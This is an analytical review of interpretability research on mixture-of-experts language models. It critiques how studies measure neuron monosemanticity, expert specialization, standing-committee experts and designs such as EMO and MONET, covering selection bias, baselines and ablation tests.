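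Which features an expert stored cleanly depended on how the router was initialized. When the initial router assigned one feature to each of four experts, each expert cleanly stored that feature and no others. When it assigned five random features to each, the experts cleanly stored only the most important one or few. In a larger test of 1,000 experts with ten dimensions each, 46 percent had no cleanly stored feature after an ordinary random start, compared with 34 percent when the initial router assigned features to experts. The experts averaged about 0.7 and 1.0 clean features, respectively.

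None of this concerns individual neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, even if each neuron still responds to several features. Nothing in the toy model favors single-concept neurons, because its hidden values, like those of a plain low-rank map, have no natural axes.

### Probes that can use only a few neurons

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examined neurons in 12 real language models, six with experts and six dense. These models had standard designs, whereas *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) changes the routing to favor interpretable experts.

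Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). An ordinary probe can combine all the neurons in a layer, so it can detect a concept spread over hundreds of them. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons (this k is unrelated to the number of active experts). They compared each neuron's average activation on tokens with and without the concept, kept the k neurons with the largest differences, and trained a linear classifier on those. If one neuron is enough to detect the concept, the probe should do nearly as well with k = 1 as with k = 64.

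They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language), 20 elements of program code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. Each concept had 5,000 example tokens, half with the concept and half without. Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of the dense models and reported the best one. In the other models, they trained a probe on each expert in every layer, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert, and again reported the best. They used three quarters of the tokens for training and the rest for testing.

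With a single neuron (k = 1), the experts often scored nearly as high as with 64, while the dense models improved considerably as k grew. The gap between them was largest at k = 1. The experts did better on nearly every concept in all four categories, and their scores varied less between concepts. Herbst and colleagues plot the main comparisons on a scale from 0.80 to 1.00. In these comparisons, the dense models had roughly as many active parameters as the models with experts.

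A larger total parameter count might explain the gap, so Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have about 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE scored clearly higher even though it uses only about 1 billion per token. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of its 8 experts per token (25%), scored lowest, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 (about 6%), scored noticeably higher. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, more than size, makes neurons less polysemantic, although they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

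A high score at k = 1 shows that a neuron separates the concept from the other tokens in the dataset, but doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic. For example, Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a probe for politicians' names uses random tokens as the other examples, a neuron that responds to any person's name will pass. They found neurons in dense models that seemed dedicated to concepts such as Python code, but concluded that the method can't establish monosemanticity. This limitation affects both kinds of model, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, though the way Herbst and colleagues selected tokens and experts might.

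### When the router has already sorted the tokens

Suppose that an expert receives 40 percent of the LaTeX tokens and 2 percent of the others. The dataset has 2,500 tokens of each kind, so the expert gets 1,000 LaTeX tokens and 50 others. A classifier that doesn't use the neurons and labels every token LaTeX is correct for about 95 percent of the expert's tokens and has an F1 of 0.976.

If a fraction p of the tokens have the concept, always answering yes gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 on balanced data. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) notes this baseline when discussing a different experiment by Herbst and colleagues, on descriptions of whole experts. In the probing experiment, Herbst and colleagues balanced the data before filtering the tokens by expert, but their paper describes no rebalancing afterwards. Keeping only the expert with the highest F1 favors experts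 whose tokens mostly have the concept.

This could produce much of the reported pattern even if the neurons didn't differ. The experts' scores would start high at k = 1 and have little room to rise, while the dense models' scores would start lower and climb. The experts' scores would also vary less between concepts. The advantage appears in all four categories, but they were all filtered the same way, so this explanation is still possible.

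It is unclear how uneven the mix of tokens in each expert was. Lasy and colleagues found that experts in two of the same models receive text from different sources in roughly the same proportions as in the text overall, which suggests that most experts get a mixture. But one unusual expert per concept is enough to produce a high best score, and an expert can also favor a part of speech without favoring any source.

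Testing an expert on the tokens routed to it makes sense because, if Korean text never reaches the expert, its neurons can't respond to Korean while the model is running. Someone reading the model's activations also knows which expert each neuron belongs to. The results are therefore decent evidence that the expert's identity and one neuron's activation are together enough to identify many of these concepts. They are weaker evidence that the activation alone is enough, since much of the separation between concepts may come from the router.

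### The best of a thousand probes

Choosing the best probe also raises the score, and raises it more for models with many experts. The table shows how many probes were compared for each concept at a given k, and the average number of test tokens per probe. Both figures follow from the models' layer and expert counts and the 1,250 test tokens per concept.

| Model | Active experts | Neurons per expert or dense layer | Competing probes | Average test tokens |
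|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 11,008 | 32 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 9,728 | 36 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 14,336 | 256 | 313 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 2,880 | 768 | 156 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 768 | 6,144 | 78 |

Herbst and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the expert, so they apparently chose it using the same test scores they reported. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time will classify 78 tokens perfectly about once in 3,700 attempts. If all 6,144 probes in Qwen3-30B-A3B were that good and their errors were independent, one or two would get a perfect score by luck. In Qwen3-4B, luck would add only about two percentage points to the score of the best of 36 equally good probes. This example exaggerates the effect because most experts are presumably worse than the best one for any given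 concept. But the reported gaps are small enough for luck to matter.

Luck could also contribute to the trend with routing sparsity. Mixtral, which had the lowest scores among the models with experts, has the fewest competing probes and the largest test sets, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has the most probes and the smallest test sets. The scores Herbst and colleagues plot all fall between 0.90 and 1.00 at every level of sparsity, so a few points gained by luck could account for much of the trend.

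The comparison with OLMo-7B controls for the total number of parameters, but not for the sorting of tokens among experts or the selection of the best probe. OLMoE had 32 times as many competing probes and about 1.05 million neurons to search, compared with 350,000 in OLMo-7B. The experts' probes had the disadvantage of fewer training tokens, although this should matter less for a probe with one neuron than for one with 64.

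### A fairer comparison

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Researchers could rebalance each expert's tokens after filtering. They could also choose the best expert on one set of tokens and report its score on another. Finally, they could report the score of a probe with k = 0, which uses no neurons and gives the same answer for every token. If that score is close to the score for k = 1, the neuron adds little.

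The most informative control would give a dense model the same advantages. Researchers could run OLMoE and OLMo-7B on the same text, pair layers at similar depths, and group the dense model's activations by the expert OLMoE chose for each token. They would then train probes within each group and report the best probe, matching the number of groups and test sizes used for OLMoE. If the gap disappears, sorting and selection were enough to explain it. If most of the gap remains, the neurons inside experts are probably easier to interpret.

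OLMoE's token groups may suit a different model poorly, which would put the dense neurons at a disadvantage. A router fitted to the dense model could sort the tokens instead. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) reports that layers of sparsely active experts can approximate the dense MLP layers of trained language models well, so such a router may be feasible.

The opposite test would score the expert neurons on all 5,000 tokens, counting a neuron's activation as zero whenever its expert didn't run. This would remove the advantage from filtering, but it would also lower the score of any neuron that covers only part of a concept. If the router spread LaTeX evenly over ten experts, each with a perfect LaTeX neuron, each neuron would miss most of the LaTeX tokens and score low.

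These tests need no new language models, and most of the original experiments run on two consumer graphics cards, according to the code page for *The Expert Strikes Back*. Testing the effect of routing sparsity would take more compute. Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B also differ in training and expert width, so isolating the effect would require training a series of models that differ only in the share of experts they run.

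## What experts specialize in

An expert can contain neurons that each respond to one concept and still handle many unrelated kinds of text. The router picks whole experts, so an expert's specialty depends on which tokens reach it and what it adds to them.

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the experts in their model Mixtral-8x7B divide text by subject. They calculated what share of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a text collection that includes arXiv papers, GitHub code and PubMed articles. They saw no obvious pattern by topic and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely. In 2026, Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b with 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. They divided each part's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 8 percent of all tokens, an expert whose tokens are 8 percent code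 scores 1 for code, and an expert that receives only code scores 12.5. Most scores were close to 1, but some experts scored clearly higher for GitHub or arXiv.

Ordinary training gives little reason to expect experts to specialize in human concepts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that experts receive different inputs, but that inputs that look alike to people needn't be close together for the router unless training explicitly rewards this.

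If experts don't divide text by subject, each may perform a narrow task, a few may serve every subject while the rest fill in details, or each may cover several unrelated topics. Recent experiments support each of these views.

### Labeling experts automatically

Herbst and colleagues, whose probes of neurons inside experts favored models with sparse routing, also tried to describe whole experts. They first looked for the passages in which an expert matters most. A large routing weight isn't enough for this, because the expert's own output may be close to zero. They used the product of the two,

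$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

which is the length of the vector that expert i adds to the residual stream at token x. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take 32 consecutive tokens from each document until there are 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 passages.
2. For each expert, keep the 40 passages that contain its largest contributions.
3. Show 20 of them to a language model, along with the three tokens that the expert's output favors most at its peaks, and ask for a description of 3 to 12 words.
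4. Give a second language model the description, ten more of the 40 passages and ten passages from other experts, and ask which ones fit.

Herbst and colleagues labeled more than 1,000 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and in Qwen3 many exceeded 0.9. One expert in OLMoE's second layer continues chemical names after fragments such as "amine". One in ERNIE's middle layers responds to "and" and "or" and promotes likely continuations. Another, in OLMoE's last layer, closes brackets in LaTeX. They conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists, and that this settles the older dispute over whether experts specialize in subjects or in individual tokens.

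This kind of description covers only the extremes. The 40 passages are fewer than one in 1,500, but an average expert in OLMoE processes an eighth of all tokens, so it probably processes at least one token in nearly every passage. It may do something quite different in the passages outside those 40. The rating of SoLU neurons had the same weakness.

Even within the 40 passages, a few striking examples can skew the description the first model writes. One OLMoE expert responds to many kinds of verbs after words like "can" and "to". The model described it as predicting verbs of achievement, based on "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail". The second model then rejected nine of ten genuine passages because they contained ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

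### Broad inputs and narrow outputs

The bracket expert illustrates why Herbst and colleagues prefer to describe experts by task rather than by subject. To compare an expert's inputs with its outputs, they sorted the model's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens. They measured how far the expert's mix of groups differs from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They did this for both the tokens the router sends to the expert and the tokens the expert's output promotes.

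| Expert in OLMoE | Received, 10 groups | Received, 5,000 groups | Promoted, 10 groups | Promoted, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Parts of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promote an unusual one. The router sends the role-playing expert mostly common words, such as "and" and "into", and the expert promotes game terms such as "raid" and "spell". The expert for names does the opposite. It receives unusual word fragments and promotes a wide variety of others. These scores cover all the tokens an expert processes in a sample of a million, so they are better evidence of what it usually does than the 40 passages are.

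These results are weaker evidence that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. Herbst and colleagues infer this from the higher scores with 5,000 groups, but merging groups can hide a difference and not create one, so the score tends to rise with the number of groups regardless of what the expert does. Low scores with ten groups would be evidence against experts covering broad subjects if the groups were subjects, but the only group they describe consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl".

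### Does the expert cause the prediction?

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether an expert affects the output as its description implies. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they had a language model use the description to write 20 short texts, each with a word that should activate the expert and a word that the expert should promote. In "address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should activate at the second "the" and promote "room". They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the score of the target word.

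The experts ran consistently on the texts written for them, when chance would have them run on one token in eight. This is better evidence of selectivity than the other two results. In most cases, the expert ranked among the top eight, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all ranks that high. On texts written for other experts, the expert didn't run at all 80 percent of the time, which is no sign of selectivity because an average expert doesn't run on 87.5 percent of tokens.

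The method measures the expert's direct contribution to the final scores. Herbst and colleagues didn't remove the expert, so later layers might compensate for its loss or depend on it in ways the ranking misses. The test provides evidence about causal use but little evidence about purity, because the texts came from the description and can't reveal a second function that the description leaves out.

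### A few experts that always run

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, does much of the work across all subjects. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each question, they recorded the routing weights at the last token, then averaged them by domain and ranked the experts.

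An expert is a candidate for the committee if it ranks among the top k in more than 80 percent of the domains (at least eight of the nine), where k is the number of routed experts that the model runs per token. Candidates are compared on their average rank and on how much their rank varies between domains. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. This can exclude an expert that is active in every domain but ranks lower than the others.

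| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Median share across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 40% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that run on every token. Its developers added them partly so that the routed experts could specialize, but committees of routed experts still formed.

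Committee members get only slightly more weight than the other experts that run. Qwen3's largest committee has five members. If all five always ran and the eight active experts split the weight equally, the committee would get 62.5 percent. It actually gets 67.0 percent. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee with 70.5 percent has four members and the model has six active experts, so an equal split would give it 66.7 percent. Since the weights are close to equal, the main thing left to explain is why the same experts keep running.

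Reading the weights at the last token may be part of the answer. If every prompt ends the same way, for example with "Answer:", the router receives nearly the same token each time and would probably choose the same experts. Load balancing doesn't rule this out, because the other experts can get their share of the load from other tokens.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four groups. They again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12 to 66 percent of the weight. But in the 14 layers for which the paper lists both results, only 8 of the 32 committee members for MMLU were also on the committee for web text. Chance would produce an overlap of about one, so a few experts do seem to handle very different texts. Still, most of the committee depends on the kind of text, which is hard to reconcile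 with calling it domain-invariant. Membership also depends on the settings. When they repeated the procedure on OLMoE with k set to 6 instead of 8, only 39 percent of the members remained.

Wang and colleagues removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time by setting its routing weights to zero and rescaling the others. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced accuracy on MMLU from 39 percent to 12, 9 and 3 percent, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3 percent to more than a third. In the worst case, only about 5 percent of the answers the model did give were right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. This looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with removing random experts or other experts that run equally often, so it is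 unclear how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

They also found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. They interpret the committee as a core for reasoning and grammar. The grammar part is plausible and fits what Jiang and colleagues concluded about Mixtral. The evidence for reasoning is rather weak, because it rests on question words going to these experts.

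### Unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert has to handle several narrow topics because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. Under their domain specialization hypothesis, each expert's topics form a coherent domain, so one expert might handle anatomy and diseases while another handles resistors and diodes. Under their superposed specialization hypothesis, named after the superposition of features in neurons, an expert's topics can be unrelated, so one might handle anatomy and resistors while another handles diseases and diodes.

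They give two reasons to expect mixed experts. One is that combining unrelated topics in an expert reduces interference. Anatomy and diseases often occur in the same text, so if they share an expert's neurons, a readout of one will often pick up some of the other. Anatomy and resistors seldom occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference.

The other reason is load balancing. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, sending all of it to a medical expert would incur a large penalty, so the router learns to spread medical tokens over many experts. This explanation holds only if the batch is small enough for a few subjects to dominate it. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, so the argument is weak for that model unless the penalty applies to smaller portions of the batch.

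To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues identified the sparse autoencoder features that most affect whether the router picks an expert. They define an expert's margin as its score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts, where k is the number of experts the router picks. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router picks two, the first expert's margin is 2 − 0 = 2 and the third expert's is 0 − 1 = −1. A positive margin means the expert runs. They estimated how much each active feature adds to the margin, then favored features that contribute more on tokens the expert receives than on tokens it doesn't. They assigned each feature to at most one expert.

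A language model described each expert's 20 best features, and an algorithm sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent domain should have all 20 in a single cluster. If the features were assigned at random among 50 equal clusters, they would occupy

$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in the deepest layer tested in each. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and injuries, to punctuation in code and formulas, to the last parts of brand names, and to diodes and resistors.

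The result is strong evidence against experts specializing in a single subject, but a count of 1 is a strict standard. With 50 clusters, anatomy and surgery may well fall in different clusters, so even a purely medical expert could score 3 or 4. The chance level is also too high if the clusters differ in size, because random features would then concentrate in the large ones, so the experts may be closer to random than they appear.

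The count also can't distinguish an expert that covers unrelated topics from one that does a single task across them. An expert that closes brackets, for example, would run in physics formulas, code and lists of references. The descriptions of the features for these contexts differ in meaning, so the features would fall into different clusters even though the expert does the same thing each time. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the processing they need. Their count measures only similarity of content, while the view of Herbst and colleagues concerns processing.

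### How the same method scores 0.8 and 0.3

Lasy and colleagues turned their features into descriptions with a method called RouterInterp. For each expert, a language model receives passages grouped by feature, for up to 45 features. Each group's feature is active in all of its passages, but the expert runs in only some of them. The model then writes one description of the expert, which can list several unrelated triggers. A second language model uses that description to judge whether the expert runs in each of 100 new passages. The expert actually runs in 15 of them.

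They also ran the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues through this test, and it did far worse than in the original paper:

| Test | Labeling method | Model | Passages with the expert | F1 of always answering "active" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Their own | Three models | 50% | 0.67 | Above 0.8 for most experts |
| Lasy and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues' | gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
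| Lasy and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues' | OLMoE-1B-7B | 15% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Lasy and colleagues | RouterInterp | gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Lasy and colleagues | RouterInterp | OLMoE-1B-7B | 15% | 0.26 | 0.60 |

Part of the drop in F1 comes from the smaller share of positive passages. A description that fits 80 percent of an expert's passages and 20 percent of the others has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.8 on a balanced set. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, it fits 12 of the positives and 17 of the negatives. Precision falls to 0.41 and F1 to 0.55, although the description still fits the same percentage of each group.

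The choice of passages probably explains much of the rest. Herbst and colleagues test a description on the same kind of extreme passages that produced it, while Lasy and colleagues test it on ordinary passages in which the expert runs. One-sentence labels based on extreme passages were often much too narrow for ordinary passages, and 19 percent of those for OLMoE scored exactly zero. Herbst and colleagues' scoring instructions also accept a rough fit, while Lasy and colleagues' instructions require the context to match, not just a word.

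RouterInterp would also score higher on a set with equal numbers of positive and negative passages. On such a set, its average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64 on gpt-oss-20b correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.7. That is still below 0.8, but its passages are harder.

The second test is more relevant to purity, which concerns everything an expert does. But it isn't entirely fair to the labels of Herbst and colleagues, because they describe where an expert has a large effect, while the test is about when the router picks it. An expert that runs on a comma and adds almost nothing still counts as fully active. It would be informative to sample passages from all of an expert's activity, in proportion to how much the expert contributes to each. If narrow labels did well on that test, experts would mostly be task specialists that also run on other text with little effect.

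RouterInterp's lead suggests that one short sentence is usually too little to describe an expert. When Lasy and colleagues gave the language model ordinary passages without grouping them by feature, the descriptions became vague, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of only 0.30. Grouping by feature improved the balance between precision and recall, but the descriptions grow almost in proportion to the number of features. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens and raised F1 by only about 0.03.

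Even the long descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that could use all the active features predicted the router's choices with an F1 of 0.73, while RouterInterp's descriptions scored about 0.46. The tests aren't identical, since the classifier classified single tokens, but putting the features into words evidently loses much of the information that predicts routing.

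### Clean neurons in a mixed expert

This is consistent with the idea that neurons inside experts are relatively monosemantic. An expert with 1,000 neurons could have 50 that respond only to Spanish verbs, 50 that respond only to resistors, and others that each respond to some other single thing. The expert as a whole would still respond to many unrelated things. The router can't send a token to the Spanish-verb neurons alone, so it would have to select the whole expert whenever a token called for any of them.

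Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found something similar in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They collected nine groups of text, one for code and two each for chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, with multiple-choice questions separated from longer answers. For each group, they measured a neuron's importance by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, including its expert's routing weight, and selected the top 6.25 percent in each layer.

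Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent. Random selections would share about 6 percent. The router's choice of the same experts explains only part of the overlap within a group. If each expert had contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random, that overlap would have been 22 to 40 percentage points lower.

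For each group, 13 to 23 percent of the experts contained 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that were important only for that group. These experts also received a larger share of that group's routing than of other groups' routing, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts serve several domains but receive more text from the domains whose neurons are unusually common in them.

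This is a stronger link between routing and subject than Lasy and colleagues found with parts of the Pile. But the two studies used different models and texts, and the groups Zhou and colleagues compared differ in language and format as well as subject. Format clearly matters, because when two samples shared a content category but only one was multiple-choice, their important neurons overlapped by only 35 percent on average. Some of the apparent specialization in medicine, for example, may be specialization in medical exam questions.

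The results also bear on the interference argument, which assumes that topics in the same expert share neurons. If every topic had its own neurons, anatomy and diseases wouldn't interfere in the same expert, and routing them to different experts would have no benefit. So pure neurons are compatible with mixed experts, but they weaken this explanation of why the experts are mixed. Zhou and colleagues measured importance for whole domains, so their results can't show whether a neuron serves one concept within a domain or many.

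### When an expert matters for a language

Many claims about specialized experts rest on evidence that the router tends to send a certain kind of text to a particular expert. This evidence shows where the text goes but not what the expert does. For example, if 1 percent of the text is Spanish, a load-balanced OLMoE expert that receives all of it still gets 92 percent of its tokens from other languages. Removing that expert might ruin the model's Spanish, even though most of what the expert does is unrelated to Spanish.

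Lasy and colleagues apply this reasoning to several findings that seem to contradict their claims. Other researchers have removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, found experts that run mainly on particular languages, and switched a model's refusals on or off by removing a few experts. Each result shows that some experts take part in an ability, but not that they do nothing else.

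The same gap affects the most direct argument for subject specialists. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for a mathematics expert in each of ten models. They used gradients to find the tokens in mathematics questions that affect the model's loss most, and scored each expert by

$$P(\text{expert}\mid\text{math})\cdot\big[P(\text{important}\mid\text{expert})-P(\text{other}\mid\text{expert})\big]$$

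They then tripled the routing weight of the highest-scoring expert. All ten models improved by 3 to 45 percent on mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

The gains are evidence that the router's usual weights aren't ideal for these questions. But every term in the score comes from mathematics text, so the same expert could also have the highest score for law. Do and colleagues compared each boosted model only with the original, not with one that had a different expert boosted, so the gain may not depend on the expert they chose.

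The score also ranks a typical expert lower the more often it runs on mathematics. Fewer than half of the tokens are counted as important, so the difference in brackets is negative for a typical expert, and multiplying it by frequency makes it more negative. To support the claim that an expert specializes in mathematics, the score would have to be calculated for other subjects too, along with a check that removing the expert hurts performance on mathematics much more than on those subjects.

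## Routing designed to produce meaningful experts

Ordinary training does little to push experts toward roles a person could describe, so several research groups have changed the design to encourage such roles. They mostly test the result by keeping or removing a set of experts.

Keeping only a set of "biology" experts tests whether the set is sufficient, although attention and other shared parts may account for much of the performance. Testing whether the set is complete and pure requires removing it and measuring how the model does on biology and on other subjects.

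### One pool of experts per document

Most documents stay on one subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use this to group experts without labeling any text. During training, their router handles each document as follows:

1. It calculates the usual probabilities for every token and averages them over the document.
2. It puts the d experts with the highest averages into a pool.
3. For each token, it sets the probabilities outside the pool to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1, and picks the top k.

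Take a document of two tokens and a layer of four experts, with d = 2 and k = 1:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The second token would normally go to expert 4, but it has to use expert 2.

The model, also called EMO, draws a random pool size for each document, from 8 experts to all 127 available to the router. In shorter trial runs with a fixed pool of 32, accuracy on MMLU was 36.6 percent with 32 experts, 29.6 percent with 8 and 33.6 percent with all of them. With random pool sizes, accuracy was 37.0 percent with 32 experts, 33.7 percent with 8 and 38.1 percent with all of them.

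The usual load-balancing penalty conflicts with the pools. Training splits each batch across many processors, and the penalty compares expert use within the few documents on one processor, so it pushes each document's tokens toward many different experts. Wang and colleagues instead measure expert use across all the processors, which lets each document use few experts as long as different documents use different ones. This made training more stable.

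The same detail strengthens an argument by Lasy and colleagues, who suspect that load balancing scatters subjects over many experts. OLMoE calculated its penalty on the small portions, not on its full batches of 4 million tokens, which had seemed too large to cause this scattering. But load balancing can't be the whole explanation, because the standard model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison apparently used the wider balancing too, and its experts still specialized in types of words.

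### Keeping a quarter of the experts

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly below the standard model on four of five benchmark groups (12.0 percent against 13.9 on GSM8K, for example) and slightly above it on MMLU.

For each subject in MMLU, Wang and colleagues used sample questions to find the experts with the highest routing probabilities and discarded the rest. The table shows the average accuracy without further training. The last column is for a model that trained normally on 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only for the final 50 billion.

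| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools added late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The standard model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 points with 16 experts, which left it little better than guessing among four options. EMO's accuracy also fell quickly toward chance with random subsets of its experts, so the choice of experts matters. One prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose them well.

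To see what the groups respond to, Wang and colleagues clustered tokens from 12,000 documents by their routing probabilities and had an AI model describe the clusters. EMO's clusters included health and wellness, news reporting, and US politics, while the standard model's included prepositions and definite articles. Part of this difference follows from the training rule, which sends all tokens of a document to the same pool. The rule doesn't require two medical articles to share a pool, but a comparison of 24 subject categories on the web suggests that they tend to. For most pairs of categories, the cosine similarity of average expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

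The groups are useful, but these tests can't establish that each one handles only its own subject. Every pool has to process whole documents, including their grammar and punctuation, so a biology group presumably does much besides biology. Wang and colleagues also didn't test one subject's group on another subject's questions.

Completeness is also untested, because Wang and colleagues never deleted a group and evaluated the rest of the model. The discarded experts may also contain biology knowledge. Random pool sizes might even encourage this duplication, since a biology article sometimes has 8 experts available and sometimes 120. Attention and the shared expert stay in place throughout. They suggest that developers could switch off the groups for gambling or adult content in products for children, but without a deletion test, it is unclear whether that would work.

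### A quarter of a million experts from 1,024 halves

If experts mix topics because a layer has too few experts, adding more should reduce the mixing. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) raises the number to 262,144 per layer.

Separate experts would be far too expensive. In the Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 neurons that read from and write to a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which takes 65,536 weights. At that size, 262,144 separate experts would need 17 billion weights in every layer. Monet instead stores 512 input halves U and 512 output halves V, and each of the 512 × 512 pairs counts as an expert:

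$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

Here σ is the activation function, and the formula leaves out the biases. The halves need only about 34 million weights per layer. The router scores input and output halves separately and multiplies the two scores to get the weight of a pair, so it never has to score 262,144 experts one by one. The sum over all pairs then separates into two factors:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i\,g'_j\,V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)=\Big(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\Big)$$

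The 1.4-billion-parameter model adds up eight such sums, each with its own scores. A second version instead divides experts into left and right halves and performs somewhat better. This version averaged 47.8 percent on eight benchmarks, against 48.4 percent for a dense model of similar size.

With this construction, the expert count overstates the size of the layer. A layer has 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, an ordinary number for a dense model with a residual stream this wide. Each half of an expert also belongs to 511 other experts, so no expert has weights of its own. Removing an expert removes only that combination of halves, and both halves remain part of other experts.

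### Removing biology and Python

Park and colleagues sorted MMLU's questions into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject, then removed each subject's experts in turn. They ran similar tests on OLMoE, removing the experts most active in a subject, and on a dense model, suppressing neurons. Averaged over the 14 removals, their results come to:

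| Model | Drop in the targeted subject, points | Drop in other subjects, points |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense model | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Removals from Monet were by far the most selective, although the methods of choosing what to remove differ between models. This is evidence about purity at the level of whole subjects. Some individual results depend on only a few questions. For instance, the 4-point drop in engineering is six questions out of 145.

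The removals were far from complete. Biology accuracy fell from 40.5 to 35.8 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent. Across all subjects, Monet started about 10 points above guessing and lost less than 3 points. Only chemistry fell from clearly above guessing to about the level of guessing.

The remaining knowledge could be in several places. An expert that the model uses equally for biology and health doesn't meet the criterion for either, so it stays in the model. Attention and the embeddings also stay. Park and colleagues didn't test how much each contributes.

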